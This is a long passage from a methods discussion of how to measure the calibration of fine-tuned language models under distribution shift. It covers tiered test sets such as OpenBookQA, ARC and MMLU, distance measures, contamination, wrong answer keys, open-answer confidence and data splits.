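Training on OpenBookQA instead of ARC-Easy lowers accuracy on the ARC-Easy questions by 7 to 11 points. On ARC-Challenge the switch makes little difference, and in two of the three rows the model trained on OpenBookQA is more accurate. If distance is measured by lost accuracy, ARC-Easy is further from OpenBookQA than ARC-Challenge is. But ARC-Easy has twice as many training questions as ARC-Challenge, so models may simply learn more from it.

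Yang and colleagues found that calibration on ARC-Challenge was better after training on OpenBookQA (ECE 22.2) than after training on ARC-Challenge itself (ECE 31.0). The small size of the ARC-Challenge training set probably explains much of this difference, so the size of the training set can matter more for calibration than a move to a neighbouring dataset.

### College physics is too close to guessing

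A set can also be so hard that the model has almost no knowledge to generalise. The uniform-guess line, the score of a model that gives every option equal probability, is a useful reference. With four options, such a model has an accuracy of about 25%, an NLL of 1.386 and a Brier score of 0.75.

In the BLoB experiments, the two plain fine-tuned models got 28.8% and 28.5% of the college physics questions right. If the test used 96 questions, as the printed percentages suggest, the standard error of a guesser's score is

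$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{96}} \approx 0.044,$$

so about 95% of guessers would score between 16% and 34%. Every method in the BLoB table falls inside that range.

If a model can't tell which of the four options is right, it gets the lowest expected NLL, 1.386, by giving them all the same probability. If it instead puts 0.7 on one option and 0.1 on each of the others, it is still right a quarter of the time, but its expected NLL rises to 1.82. The plain models had an NLL of about 1.65 on physics, and Laplace-LoRA was the only method in the table that got below 1.386.

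The possible gain from getting below it is tiny. A model with accuracy $a$ that always stated a confidence of exactly $a$, and split the rest evenly, would have an NLL of

$$-a \ln a - (1-a) \ln \frac{1-a}{3}.$$

The next table compares this value with the NLL of plain fine-tuning. The physics row comes from the BLoB run without weight decay, and the other rows come from Yang and colleagues.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | NLL with one correct confidence | NLL of plain fine-tuning |
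|---|---|---|---|
| College physics | 28.8 | 1.38 | 1.66 |
| Law | 37.4 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Health | 48.3 | 1.26 | 2.09 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

A model could achieve a lower NLL than the third column shows by being more confident on the questions it gets right, but at 29% accuracy there are few such questions. On physics, flattening all the probabilities would improve the NLL from 1.66 to 1.39 without adding any knowledge of physics, so a good score on this set is little evidence that the model generalises.

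The original law group is less affected. With about 1,760 questions, an accuracy of 37.4% is more than ten standard errors above 25%, so the model is doing better than guessing. Whether a set is at the floor also depends on the model, so it makes sense to run the base model on each candidate set before assigning it to a tier.

### Measuring distance separately from the score

Some researchers define a shift by its difficulty. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) counts dataset splits as out-of-distribution if a model trained on other data struggles on them, without specifying what makes them hard. This is a reasonable way to find difficult test cases, but it can't show that accuracy falls with distance, because the splits were chosen for their low accuracy.

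Embedding similarity is an alternative that doesn't use the fine-tuned model's score. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, used one called SimCSE to build BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets in five language tasks. They averaged the embeddings of the texts in each dataset, then computed the cosine similarity between the averages of two datasets. On their scale, 100 means the averages point in the same direction.

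For each task, Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other candidates. They used T5-large for four tasks and DeBERTa-large for the fifth, recognising names in text. Similarity predicted accuracy poorly.

| Training set | Test set | Similarity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Amazon reviews | 100 | 90.9 |
| Amazon reviews | DynaSent, adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 47.4 |
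| Amazon reviews | IMDb film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| Amazon reviews | SST film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| Civil Comments | Civil Comments | 100 | 87.2 |
| Civil Comments | AdvCivil, altered comments | 95.2 | 57.5 |
| Civil Comments | HSOL, tweets | 51.0 | 76.0 |

The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy is 0.37 for sentiment, −0.32 for toxic comments and 0.04 for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). These values were calculated from the full tables, excluding the training sets. They are imprecise because each task has only six or seven test sets, but they show no sign of a strong relationship.

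Some of the exceptions have clear causes. The Amazon set has positive, negative and neutral reviews, but IMDb has no neutral ones. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) counts a change in the mix of labels as a kind of distribution shift, and here the absence of neutral reviews probably made the test easier. AdvCivil consists of Civil Comments texts to which an automated attack added typing errors and distracting sentences. The topics stay the same, so the average embedding hardly changes, but the model's accuracy falls by 30 points.

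An average also hides differences of form. Yuan and colleagues regard IMDb and SST as too similar to serve as a training and test pair, with a similarity of 84.6, yet IMDb reviews average about 230 words and SST texts about 19. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) uses the same pair, with SST in its two-class form, as an example of a shift in which the task stays the same and something other than meaning changes. For the same reason, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge would probably be almost the same distance from OpenBookQA if measured with embeddings.

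### What BOSS selects for

Yuan and colleagues chose the test sets in BOSS by both similarity and difficulty. For each task, they first chose a large and varied training set. They then took at most one test set from each text source, excluded candidates that were too similar to the training set, and favoured the remaining ones on which the trained model's accuracy fell most.

In practice, they made exceptions to the similarity rule when building BOSS. For toxic comments, they rejected two datasets with similarities of 79.6 and 76.2 but kept AdvCivil at 95.2, because they wanted an adversarial set and its construction explained the overlap. WANLI, one of the inference test sets, has a similarity of 85.2 to its training set. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes BOSS as made up of the pairs with the lowest semantic similarity, which leaves out the exceptions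 and the role of difficulty. According to the same survey, the test sets for an earlier benchmark, GLUE-X, were picked directly, much as Yang and colleagues picked theirs.

The BOSS procedure produces a demanding benchmark, as intended, but it selects on the result, which is a drawback for a graded test. If a researcher picked MMLU subjects by how far a fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped, the large-shift tier would show a large drop whether or not its subjects were far from school science. It would be better to set the tiers using a measure of distance before running the fine-tuned model.

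### Two other measures of distance

A classifier can measure how easily two datasets can be told apart. The researcher mixes equal numbers of questions from OpenBookQA and a candidate set, trains a small classifier to predict where each question came from, and tests it on questions it hasn't seen. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, a common measure of distance is

$$d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

This gives 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin toss and 2 when it never makes a mistake.

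The classifier can use any consistent difference between the question sets to tell them apart. Professional law questions are much longer than OpenBookQA questions, so it could separate them by length alone. Health, law and physics might then all come out near 2, and the measure would fail to rank them. Matching the questions on length and removing formatting would help. A set of 100 questions is also small, because some of them are needed to train the classifier.

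Computing the loss of the base model (the model before fine-tuning) takes only one pass over the questions. The loss on the question's words measures how predictable the text is to the model. The loss on the correct answer measures how hard the question is, so using it as a measure of distance would again confuse distance with difficulty.

The tiers are about distance from OpenBookQA, but the loss on the question text reflects everything the model read in pre-training. A legal question in standard phrasing may therefore be very predictable even though nothing like it occurs in OpenBookQA. Average loss per token also tends to be higher for short texts, because the model has less context to predict from.

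None of these measures is good enough to use alone. If embeddings and a length-matched classifier rank the sets in the same order, that order is more credible than one based on judgement. If they disagree, it would be safer to call the sets "different" than "near" and "far".

### Matching difficulty and reversing the direction

A researcher can control for difficulty by comparing questions that are equally hard for the base model. The researcher runs the base model on all candidate questions, sorts the questions into bands by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and draws the same number from each band for every test set. If the model then has a higher ECE on the matched health questions than on the matched ARC questions after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, that would be evidence that something other than difficulty affects calibration.

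Matching questions by difficulty has to allow for lucky guesses. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right, and those 25 would look easy. If the researcher shuffles the options and asks those questions again, accuracy falls back towards 25%. Averaging the base model's probabilities over several orders of the options reduces the effect of luck. The law and health groups have enough questions for this matching, but the individual college exams do not.

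Matching can also remove part of the effect of distance. The base model may find law hard because it has read little about law, which is part of what people mean by unfamiliar material. A difference that remains after matching is good evidence that distance has an effect, but finding no difference doesn't show that distance is harmless.

Training in the reverse direction avoids this problem, because the distance between two datasets is the same both ways while their difficulty is not. Let $E_{AB}$ be the ECE after training on dataset $A$ and testing on dataset $B$. Two datasets give four results, and the effect of distance is

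$$\frac{E_{AB} + E_{BA}}{2} - \frac{E_{AA} + E_{BB}}{2}.$$

If the questions in $B$ are hard, $E_{AB}$ and $E_{BB}$ both rise, and the effect cancels out as long as the two increases are about equal. The same goes for a training set that makes models overconfident everywhere, perhaps because it is small.

The main tables of Yang and colleagues contain three of the four results for OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. ECE was 16.1 for training and testing on OpenBookQA, 31.0 for training and testing on ARC-Challenge, and 22.2 for training on OpenBookQA and testing on ARC-Challenge. Distance would raise ECE overall only if a model trained on ARC-Challenge had an ECE above 16.1 + 31.0 − 22.2 = 24.9 on OpenBookQA. Checking this would take one more evaluation of a model that already exists. Training on MMLU and testing on OpenBookQA would be more work, because the researcher would have to set aside some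 of the MMLU test questions for training and cut OpenBookQA to the same size to keep the comparison fair.

### A threshold that fails in one direction

An experiment on a different task shows how much direction can matter. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers to a request is better. The method accepts a judgement only if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. It sets the threshold using questions with known answers so that, on average, at most 10% of the accepted judgements are wrong. The guarantee holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as these.

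Badshah and colleagues set a threshold on one benchmark and applied it to another, using four models and 500 random splits of the data. All four models were most accurate on RewardBench, followed by Chatbot Arena and then MT-Bench.

| Threshold set on | Applied to | Error rate among accepted judgements |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 0.157 to 0.193 |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 0.149 to 0.203 |
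| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 0.099 to 0.122 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 0.079 to 0.099 |
| Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 0.038 to 0.067 |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 0.035 to 0.053 |

Thresholds set on the easiest benchmark led to error rates of up to twice the target on the harder ones. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks were too cautious on the easiest one. With Qwen2.5-32B, a threshold set on MT-Bench accepted 67% of the RewardBench judgements, although one set on RewardBench could accept 98% and still meet the target.

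Badshah and colleagues describe transfer between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as successful, but three of the four models slightly exceeded 0.10 when the threshold came from Chatbot Arena, the easier of the two. None did when it came from MT-Bench.

Distance alone can't explain these results, because the distance between RewardBench and MT-Bench is the same in both directions. The experiment involved no fine-tuning or multiple-choice exams, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the tier test. But the tier test always goes from a fairly easy set to sets that are at least as hard, and the thresholds failed in that direction. Adding an easy but distant set would show whether confidence becomes too low there.

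### Questions the model saw in pre-training

The tiers describe distance from the fine-tuning data, but the model was first trained on far more text, which may include some of the large-shift questions together with their answers. Those questions would then not be new to the model. About 43% of the ARC questions had already appeared in a 2016 competition on the website Kaggle, and the MMLU questions came from freely available sources.

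Training data can cover the subject of a test without containing its questions. Clark and colleagues collected 14 million science-related sentences from the web and estimated from a sample that these sentences mention knowledge relevant to 95% of the ARC-Challenge questions. A model that learned from such sentences is working as intended. Memorising a question and its answer is a problem, because the model's accuracy and confidence on that question are then weak evidence of how it would do on similar ones.

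If the model has memorised more questions from one tier than from another, this distorts the measured gaps between tiers. Memorised MMLU questions would make the large shift look smaller than it is, while memorised ARC questions would make the step from ARC to MMLU look larger. The direction of the error is hard to guess without access to the pre-training data.

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions. Otherwise they can shuffle the answer options or reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls, which would suggest that the model had memorised the published version. Questions written after the model's training cutoff are less likely to have been memorised, though they may also differ in difficulty.

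### Wrong answer keys

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from mistakes in the test. In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues published MMLU-Redux, a sample of MMLU questions they had checked by hand. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions in the sample, including wrong answer keys, unclear questions and questions with more than one correct option. Virology supplies 166 of the 1,540 questions in the health group.

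Suppose that a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, and that each wrong key is equally likely to point to any of the three incorrect options. A model with a true accuracy of $a$ would then have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1 - w) + \frac{(1 - a)\,w}{3}.$$

If 30% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 64%. Even if it were perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.9, its measured ECE would be 26 points. A model that is right 48% of the time, about the level of Llama-2-7B on health, would lose only 9 points of accuracy, because many of its answers were already wrong.

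A loss of 9 points on virology lowers accuracy across the whole health group by about one point, so wrong answer keys in virology can explain very little of the ECE of 34.2 that Yang and colleagues measured. Wrong keys matter more for stronger models, because more of their correct answers are marked wrong. The simplest remedy is to report the scores with and without the questions that the audit flagged.

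## Adding specialised sets: expert subjects, languages, answer formats and open answers

MMLU questions differ from OpenBookQA questions in subject, level and difficulty all at once, so any of these differences could cause a high ECE on the large-shift tier. Researchers can narrow down the cause by adding specialised transfer sets that each change mainly one thing, such as the subject, the language, the number of options or the form of the answer. Few published sets change only one thing, so researchers need to choose what to compare each set with as carefully as they choose the set itself.

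### New subjects in the same format

For a new subject, the best comparison is a model trained on that subject. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on ARC-Easy and tested it on three other multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge, SciQ and CommonsenseQA. SciQ covers physics, chemistry and biology, while CommonsenseQA covers everyday situations and has five options instead of four. Each test set has at least 1,000 questions. For ARC-Challenge and SciQ, the paper also reports results for a model trained on the set itself.

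| Test set | Accuracy (%), trained on ARC-Easy | ECE (%), trained on ARC-Easy | ECE as a share of the error rate | Accuracy (%), trained on the set itself | ECE (%), trained on the set itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (ID) | 92.8 | 6.5 | 91% | 92.8 | 6.5 |
| SciQ | 92.4 | 6.7 | 89% | 93.4 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 18.3 | 90% | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1 | 25.4 | 91% | – | – |

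Training on a different dataset worsened accuracy and calibration only slightly. The model trained on ARC-Easy scored 1.5 points lower in accuracy on ARC-Challenge and 1.0 point lower on SciQ than models trained on those sets, and its ECE was 1.0 and 0.3 points higher. The large difference in ECE between SciQ and ARC-Challenge comes almost entirely from the questions.

On every set, ECE was about 90% of the error rate, close to the maximum for an overconfident model. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was between 97.5% and 99.4% on all four sets. For plain fine-tuning, the added sets therefore measured little beyond the error rate. CommonsenseQA changes both the subject and the number of options, and without a model trained on it, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the ECE of 25.4.

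The added sets are more informative about methods that improve calibration. Xie and colleagues propose EUA-Cal, a method based on the observation that models are better calibrated early in fine-tuning. On SciQ, further training raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 93.0% to 93.4%, but raised its ECE from 2.8 to 6.3. EUA-Cal saves the early model, or sometimes the model before any fine-tuning, then trains with two added penalties. One penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the early model. The other compares the model's probabilities with ones based on how close the early model's internal representation of a question is to its average representation of questions whose correct answer is A, of those whose correct answer is B, and so on.

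The next table compares ECE on ARC-Challenge for four methods. MIT-A trains on blends of pairs of examples, and IB-EDL limits how much evidence the model can attach to any option.

| Method | ECE (%), trained on ARC-Challenge | ECE (%), trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| MIT-A | 6.5 | 16.8 |
| IB-EDL | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| EUA-Cal | 3.6 | 9.3 |

MIT-A removes more than half of the error when the training and test questions come from the same dataset, but hardly any when they come from different ones. EUA-Cal removes nearly four fifths of the error with the same dataset and about half with different ones, though in the latter case its accuracy on ARC-Challenge is 2.2 points below that of plain fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues chose several settings separately for each training set, so some of the difference between the columns may come from tuning rather than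 distance.

### Expert subjects need separate scores

Expert questions matter most in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medicine, but a pooled score can hide mistakes on these questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They report one ECE for the whole pool, so finding the ECE for medical questions would require scoring MedMCQA separately.

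The same experiments give a reason to collect labelled questions from the intended subject. Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, already trained on human preferences, started with an ECE of 17.8. Temperature scaling lowered it to 2.2 with questions from the pool, but raised it to 25.1 in the out-of-domain setting, where the training data were general instructions. Two of the other three models improved there and one got worse.

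A researcher with several hundred labelled medical questions might therefore do better to use some of them to fit a temperature, even though this leaves fewer for testing. Jin and colleagues had enough questions to set aside 1,000 for this purpose, but many expert collections contain fewer than 1,000 in total.

### More options, and more similar ones

A model that sorts customer messages may have to choose between dozens of categories instead of four answers. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well models stay calibrated after this change. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on a mixture of four tasks: sorting news articles, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, and ARC-Challenge. They trained the smaller model on 500 examples per task and the larger one on 250.

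Their prompt numbers the options in square brackets and ends with an open bracket. An option's score is the log-probability of its number followed by the closing bracket, so "1]" and "12]" are scored separately. A softmax over these scores gives the probabilities, as it does with letters.

The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent. The tuned models also use a temperature fitted on validation questions from the training tasks.

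| Test set | Options | 0.6B untuned | 0.6B tuned | 4B untuned | 4B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions from the four tasks | 2 to 5 | 73.3 / 17.8 | 78.5 / 1.8 | 91.1 / 8.4 | 91.4 / 3.8 |
| Such questions with the options rotated | 2 to 5 | 70.6 / 19.9 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 92.6 / 7.6 | 89.9 / 4.9 |
| Such questions with a near-duplicate option added | 3 to 6 | 59.3 / 27.8 | 69.3 / 7.7 | 89.7 / 9.5 | 89.1 / 7.5 |
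| MMLU | 4 | 43.4 / 34.6 | 46.5 / 9.5 | 71.0 / 26.0 | 71.3 / 7.7 |
| Financial news posts from Twitter | 20 | 27.6 / 58.2 | 38.2 / 11.4 | 60.2 / 37.5 | 59.5 / 16.7 |
| Banking77, customer messages | 77 | 18.4 / 47.2 | 19.2 / 10.8 | 55.4 / 40.0 | 56.3 / 12.8 |

Banking77 combines a new subject with 77 options, some of them similar to each other. Random guessing would give 1.3% accuracy, so the small model's 18% is well above chance. A uniform guess would give an NLL of ln 77, about 4.34. The number of options alone doesn't explain the miscalibration, because ECE is higher on the Twitter set, which has 20 options, than on Banking77 in three of the four columns.

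Unfamiliarity seems to account for much of the low accuracy. Li and Wagle, who devised the scoring method, had fine-tuned the same 0.6B model on a mixture that included intent data (messages labelled by what the customer wants), and it reached 54.9% on Banking77. Saeed and colleagues left intent data out of training so that Banking77 would be a real shift from the training data. With the same 77 options and Li and Wagle's sample size, the model reached only 20.4%.

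The near-duplicate test is much cleaner, because it adds one misleading option to questions from the training tasks and changes nothing else. The set with rotated options is a good control because it also has 204 questions. Before tuning, the small model was 11 points less accurate with the near-duplicate than with rotated options, and its ECE was 8 points higher. After tuning, it was still 7.5 points less accurate, but the ECEs were almost equal because its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, as it should. The larger model was barely affected.

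On the Banking77 and Twitter sets, the small model's confidence poorly predicted which of its answers were correct, even after tuning. Between 30% and 60% of its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong, or about 8 to 15 of the top 25 in each 500-question set.

Saeed and colleagues also looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%. For the small model, a threshold on the highest probability, set on the training tasks and two other datasets, missed this target in 15 of 27 tests on shifted sets. A score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities missed it in 5. The researchers suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options.

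In another test, they deleted the correct option, so every remaining answer was wrong. The softmax still makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1, so the best a model can do is spread them evenly. The threshold on the highest probability rejected only about 35% of these questions for either model. This weakness cannot show up on an MMLU subject, because its questions are all supposed to have a correct option.

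### Confidence and correctness without answer letters

Open answers have no list of options to compute a softmax over, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so researchers must choose new definitions of confidence and correctness.

One definition of confidence uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Their product would penalise long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens:

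$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71. Both numbers depend on the wording as well as the answer, so a model that splits its probability between "USA" and "United States" gets a low value even though both names refer to the same country.

Repeated sampling avoids this problem. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives "Paris" seven times, "Lyon" twice and "Marseille" once, its confidence in Paris is 0.7. In their open-answer tests, Jin and colleagues group answers with the same meaning and use each group's share as the confidence in that answer. They call the resulting calibration error Sem-ECE. The method requires many model runs per question, and a model that keeps repeating the same mistake still gets a high confidence in it.

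In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) train a separate calibrator using only two answers to each training question and a record of whether they agree. One pair of answers is weak evidence about a single question, but across many questions with similar scores, the share of pairs that agree estimates how often the model repeats its answer. They fit a non-decreasing step function that converts scores into these shares. Once trained, the calibrator needs only one answer to a new question. It estimates how consistent the model is rather than how often it is right, so it works only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be correct.

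A researcher can also ask the model for a probability, but its meaning depends on when the model gives it. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train models to give one confidence before they start reasoning and another after they have answered. If a model solves a problem in six out of eight attempts, the training target for the first confidence is 0.75 in every attempt, because at that point the model has only the question. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. A test that mixed the two would be comparing forecasts of the model's success rate on a question with forecasts of whether a particular answer is correct.

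For mathematics, Zollo and colleagues mark a model's final answer correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, so "0.5" and "1/2" count as different. For general questions, they ignore capitals and accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it, so "York" would count as correct when the reference is "New York". The prompt asks for the final answer in a box, and they mark a response without one as wrong. They excluded three of their nine models from the general questions because those models followed this instruction too unreliably there.

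The matching rule affects measured calibration. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with an average confidence of 80%. If a strict rule accepts 60 of those answers and a lenient rule accepts 70, the model is overconfident by 20 points under the strict rule and by 10 points under the lenient one, even though its answers are the same.

With open answers, the Brier score usually compares one confidence $p$ with one outcome $c$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages $(p - c)^2$. These values aren't comparable with the four-option Brier scores used for multiple-choice sets. There is no uniform-guess line either, since nobody knows how many answers were possible. A useful substitute is the score of a model that always states its own accuracy $a$ as its confidence:

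$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a)$$

A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and gives every answer 40% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24. A model with the same accuracy and a higher Brier score would do better to give every answer 40% confidence.

### Other languages and other mathematics problems

Zollo and colleagues trained a calibrator on one set of questions and applied it to another, without fine-tuning their models for these tests. Their results therefore concern whether a correction to confidence transfers. One of the calibrator's two versions corrects the model's token probabilities, and the other first learns a new score from the model's internal state.

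For languages, they used 125 mathematics problems from the PolyMath benchmark in each of English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. They split the languages into two groups in four different ways, such as Romance and other languages, and transferred the calibrator in both directions. For mathematics, they transferred it between PolyMath and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For general questions, they transferred it in both directions between each pair of TriviaQA, WebQuestions and SciQ, with SciQ's answer options removed.

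The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over the models. "Same" means that the calibrator's training and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics, same | Mathematics, other | General questions, same | General questions, other | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
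| Learned score, corrected | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 repeated samples | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

The first and last rows involve no calibrator and hardly change between "same" and "other", so the test questions were about equally difficult in both settings. The increases in the middle rows therefore come from the transfer.

Correcting the token probabilities gave the best or nearly the best ECE when the correction was fitted and tested on the same dataset. Transferring the correction between GSM8K and PolyMath made calibration worse than using no correction, while transferring it between language groups still lowered ECE from 13.5 to 8.1. GSM8K and PolyMath differ in their problems as well as their mix of languages, so the comparison suggests that the change of problems did more harm than the change of languages. A single "multilingual mathematics" set could not have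 separated these two effects.

The language test groups English, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian as "non-Romance", which gives 500 problems but doesn't show how reliable the model's confidence is in Arabic alone. Measuring that would require reporting Arabic separately, with only 125 problems. If a multilingual set consists of translations, all versions of a problem should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the calibrator may be fitted on translations of test problems.

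The Brier scores are less encouraging than the ECEs. If each model had always stated its own accuracy on the set, the average Brier score would have been about 0.114 for mathematics and 0.227 for general questions, calculated from the accuracies that Zollo and colleagues list. Their learned score, after transfer to another dataset, did worse, with 0.126 and 0.244. It brought confidence closer to accuracy on average, but did not separate right from wrong answers well enough to beat a constant confidence. However, a user would need labelled answers from the new set to choose the right constant, while the calibrator needs none. Repeated sampling clearly beat the constant, with 0.066 and 0.184, but required 100 extra answers per question.

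### Open answers on unfamiliar facts

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and tested them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Both sets ask for short open answers, so only the questions changed. Their method, CALM, trains on two levels. The lower level fits the model to the correct answers in the training set. The upper level adjusts a scale and a shift for every token in the vocabulary to make the model's probabilities on held-out questions as spread out as possible.

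Averaged over four models, Sem-ECE on TriviaQA was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 6.7% with CALM. Three other methods made calibration worse. A fixed penalty on concentrated probabilities raised Sem-ECE to 10.2%, and a fine-tuning method designed for calibration raised it to 11.1%, even with its main setting tuned for each model. Label smoothing, which trains the model to put slightly less than full probability on the correct answer, raised it to 64.6%.

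Vicuna-7B, one of the models, had a Sem-ECE of 100% after label smoothing. Sem-ECE can only be that high if, for every question, all the sampled answers agree and are wrong. The model had evidently stopped answering properly, which is hard to notice in a test that only compares the probabilities of four letters.

The starting value of 8.5% comes from models that had never trained on PopQA. The comparison therefore shows how fine-tuning on PopQA affected calibration on TriviaQA, but not how much worse calibrated the tuned models are on TriviaQA than on PopQA. Measuring that would require each tuned model's Sem-ECE on held-out PopQA questions. CALM's advantage also varies by model, with Sem-ECE halving on Mistral-7B, from 7.4% to 3.7%, but rising very slightly on OLMo-2-7B.

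Finlay and colleagues tested models on questions further from their training data. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters using CALIBER, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and accurate confidence both before and after reasoning. On BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems, the 7B model's ECE was 52.5% lower than with the best method that uses a single confidence. They then tested on three sets outside mathematics: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which have factual questions. On GPQA and TriviaQA, CALIBER had the best ECE and Brier score of the methods compared, and it was competitive on SimpleQA.

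They also compared different training targets. Matching each target to the point at which the model gives its confidence reduced calibration error on all three of these sets, and helped more there than on mathematics.

These three sets differ from mathematics in subject and may also differ in how much reasoning helps. Working through a problem step by step can reveal a mistake in a calculation, but it will rarely supply the year of a battle that a model has never learned. Measuring confidence after reasoning may therefore add less on TriviaQA than on mathematics. GPQA falls between the two because its questions require both expert knowledge and reasoning. A researcher could compare confidence before and after reasoning on each set to find out which of these differences matter.

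### Scores that don't line up

Each specialised set has its own way of measuring calibration, which limits comparisons with the standard tiers. Xie and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width, Zollo and colleagues use 12 bins with equal numbers of answers, and Jin and colleagues bin the shares of repeated samples.

Even within one study, the choice of bins can decide which method looks best. Xie and colleagues trained models on ARC-Easy and tested them on SciQ. With bins of equal width, the ECE was 2.3 for a method called EDL and 2.5 for EUA-Cal. With an equal number of answers in each bin, the same predictions gave 5.5 for EDL and 3.1 for EUA-Cal, which reversed the ranking.

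It is safest to compare an added set only with a control set from the same study that has the same size, bins and matching rule. Saeed and colleagues used rotated options as the control for the near-duplicate test. For a new language, the control could be the same problems in English.

### Strong models make too few mistakes

A test of calibration needs wrong answers, and strong models produce few of them. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, has 198 questions. A model that answered 96% correctly would make only about eight errors.

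With eight errors in 198 questions, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 8%, so an average confidence of 92% would fit the data about as well as one of 98%. Any test of whether the model is less confident when it is wrong would also depend on just those eight wrong answers, an average of two per bin if there are four bins.

Small models have the same problem on easier sets. In the experiments of Saeed and colleagues, the untuned Qwen3-4B got 98% of 300 SciQ questions right, leaving only six errors. Larger test sets help because they leave more errors at a similar accuracy. After Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, it answered 97.3% of the 2,376 test questions correctly and got about 64 wrong.

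A researcher can plan for this by first deciding how many errors the test needs. Getting $E$ errors from a model with accuracy $a$ takes about $E/(1-a)$ questions. At 96% accuracy, 100 errors require 2,500 questions, whereas at 70% about 333 are enough. Writing 2,500 new graduate-level questions would be very expensive, so making the existing questions harder is usually more practical.

Adding a similar option had little effect on the stronger model, but removing all the options can have a large effect. Saeed and colleagues found that the untuned Qwen3-0.6B got 92.7% of SciQ questions right with options, while Zollo and colleagues found that it got 40.9% right without them. Other factors may explain some of this difference, because the two teams used different prompts and samples, and SciQ supplies supporting passages that a prompt may or may not include.

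Qwen3-14B, the largest model that Zollo and colleagues tested, still had 31% of its answers to the open SciQ questions marked wrong, or about 307 out of 1,000. Some of these answers were probably correct but worded in a way that the matching rule did not recognise.

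## Running the test: data splits, prompts, checkpoints and tuning

After choosing the question sets, a researcher has to decide which questions to train on, when to stop training, how to read the model's answers and what to adjust afterwards. Papers often cover these decisions in a sentence or an appendix, but the decisions can change ECE by more than a new method does.

### Keeping decisions away from the test questions

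The fine-tuning dataset must contain three groups of questions. The model learns from the training questions. The researcher uses the validation questions to make decisions, such as when to stop training, and uses the test questions only to calculate the final score.

Yang and colleagues used the public validation questions as the test set for all six datasets in their ID experiments, possibly because the test answers for two of them, WinoGrande and BoolQ, aren't public. (In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. In BoolQ, it answers true-or-false questions about a passage.) Testing on the validation questions left no separate validation set, so they ran the experiments in two ways.

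In the first, they trained on all the training questions and held none back for tuning. This works for Laplace-LoRA because it can use the training questions alone to set its main parameter, which controls how widely the added weights vary. Temperature scaling needs labelled questions that the model hasn't trained on, so it can't be used in this setup.

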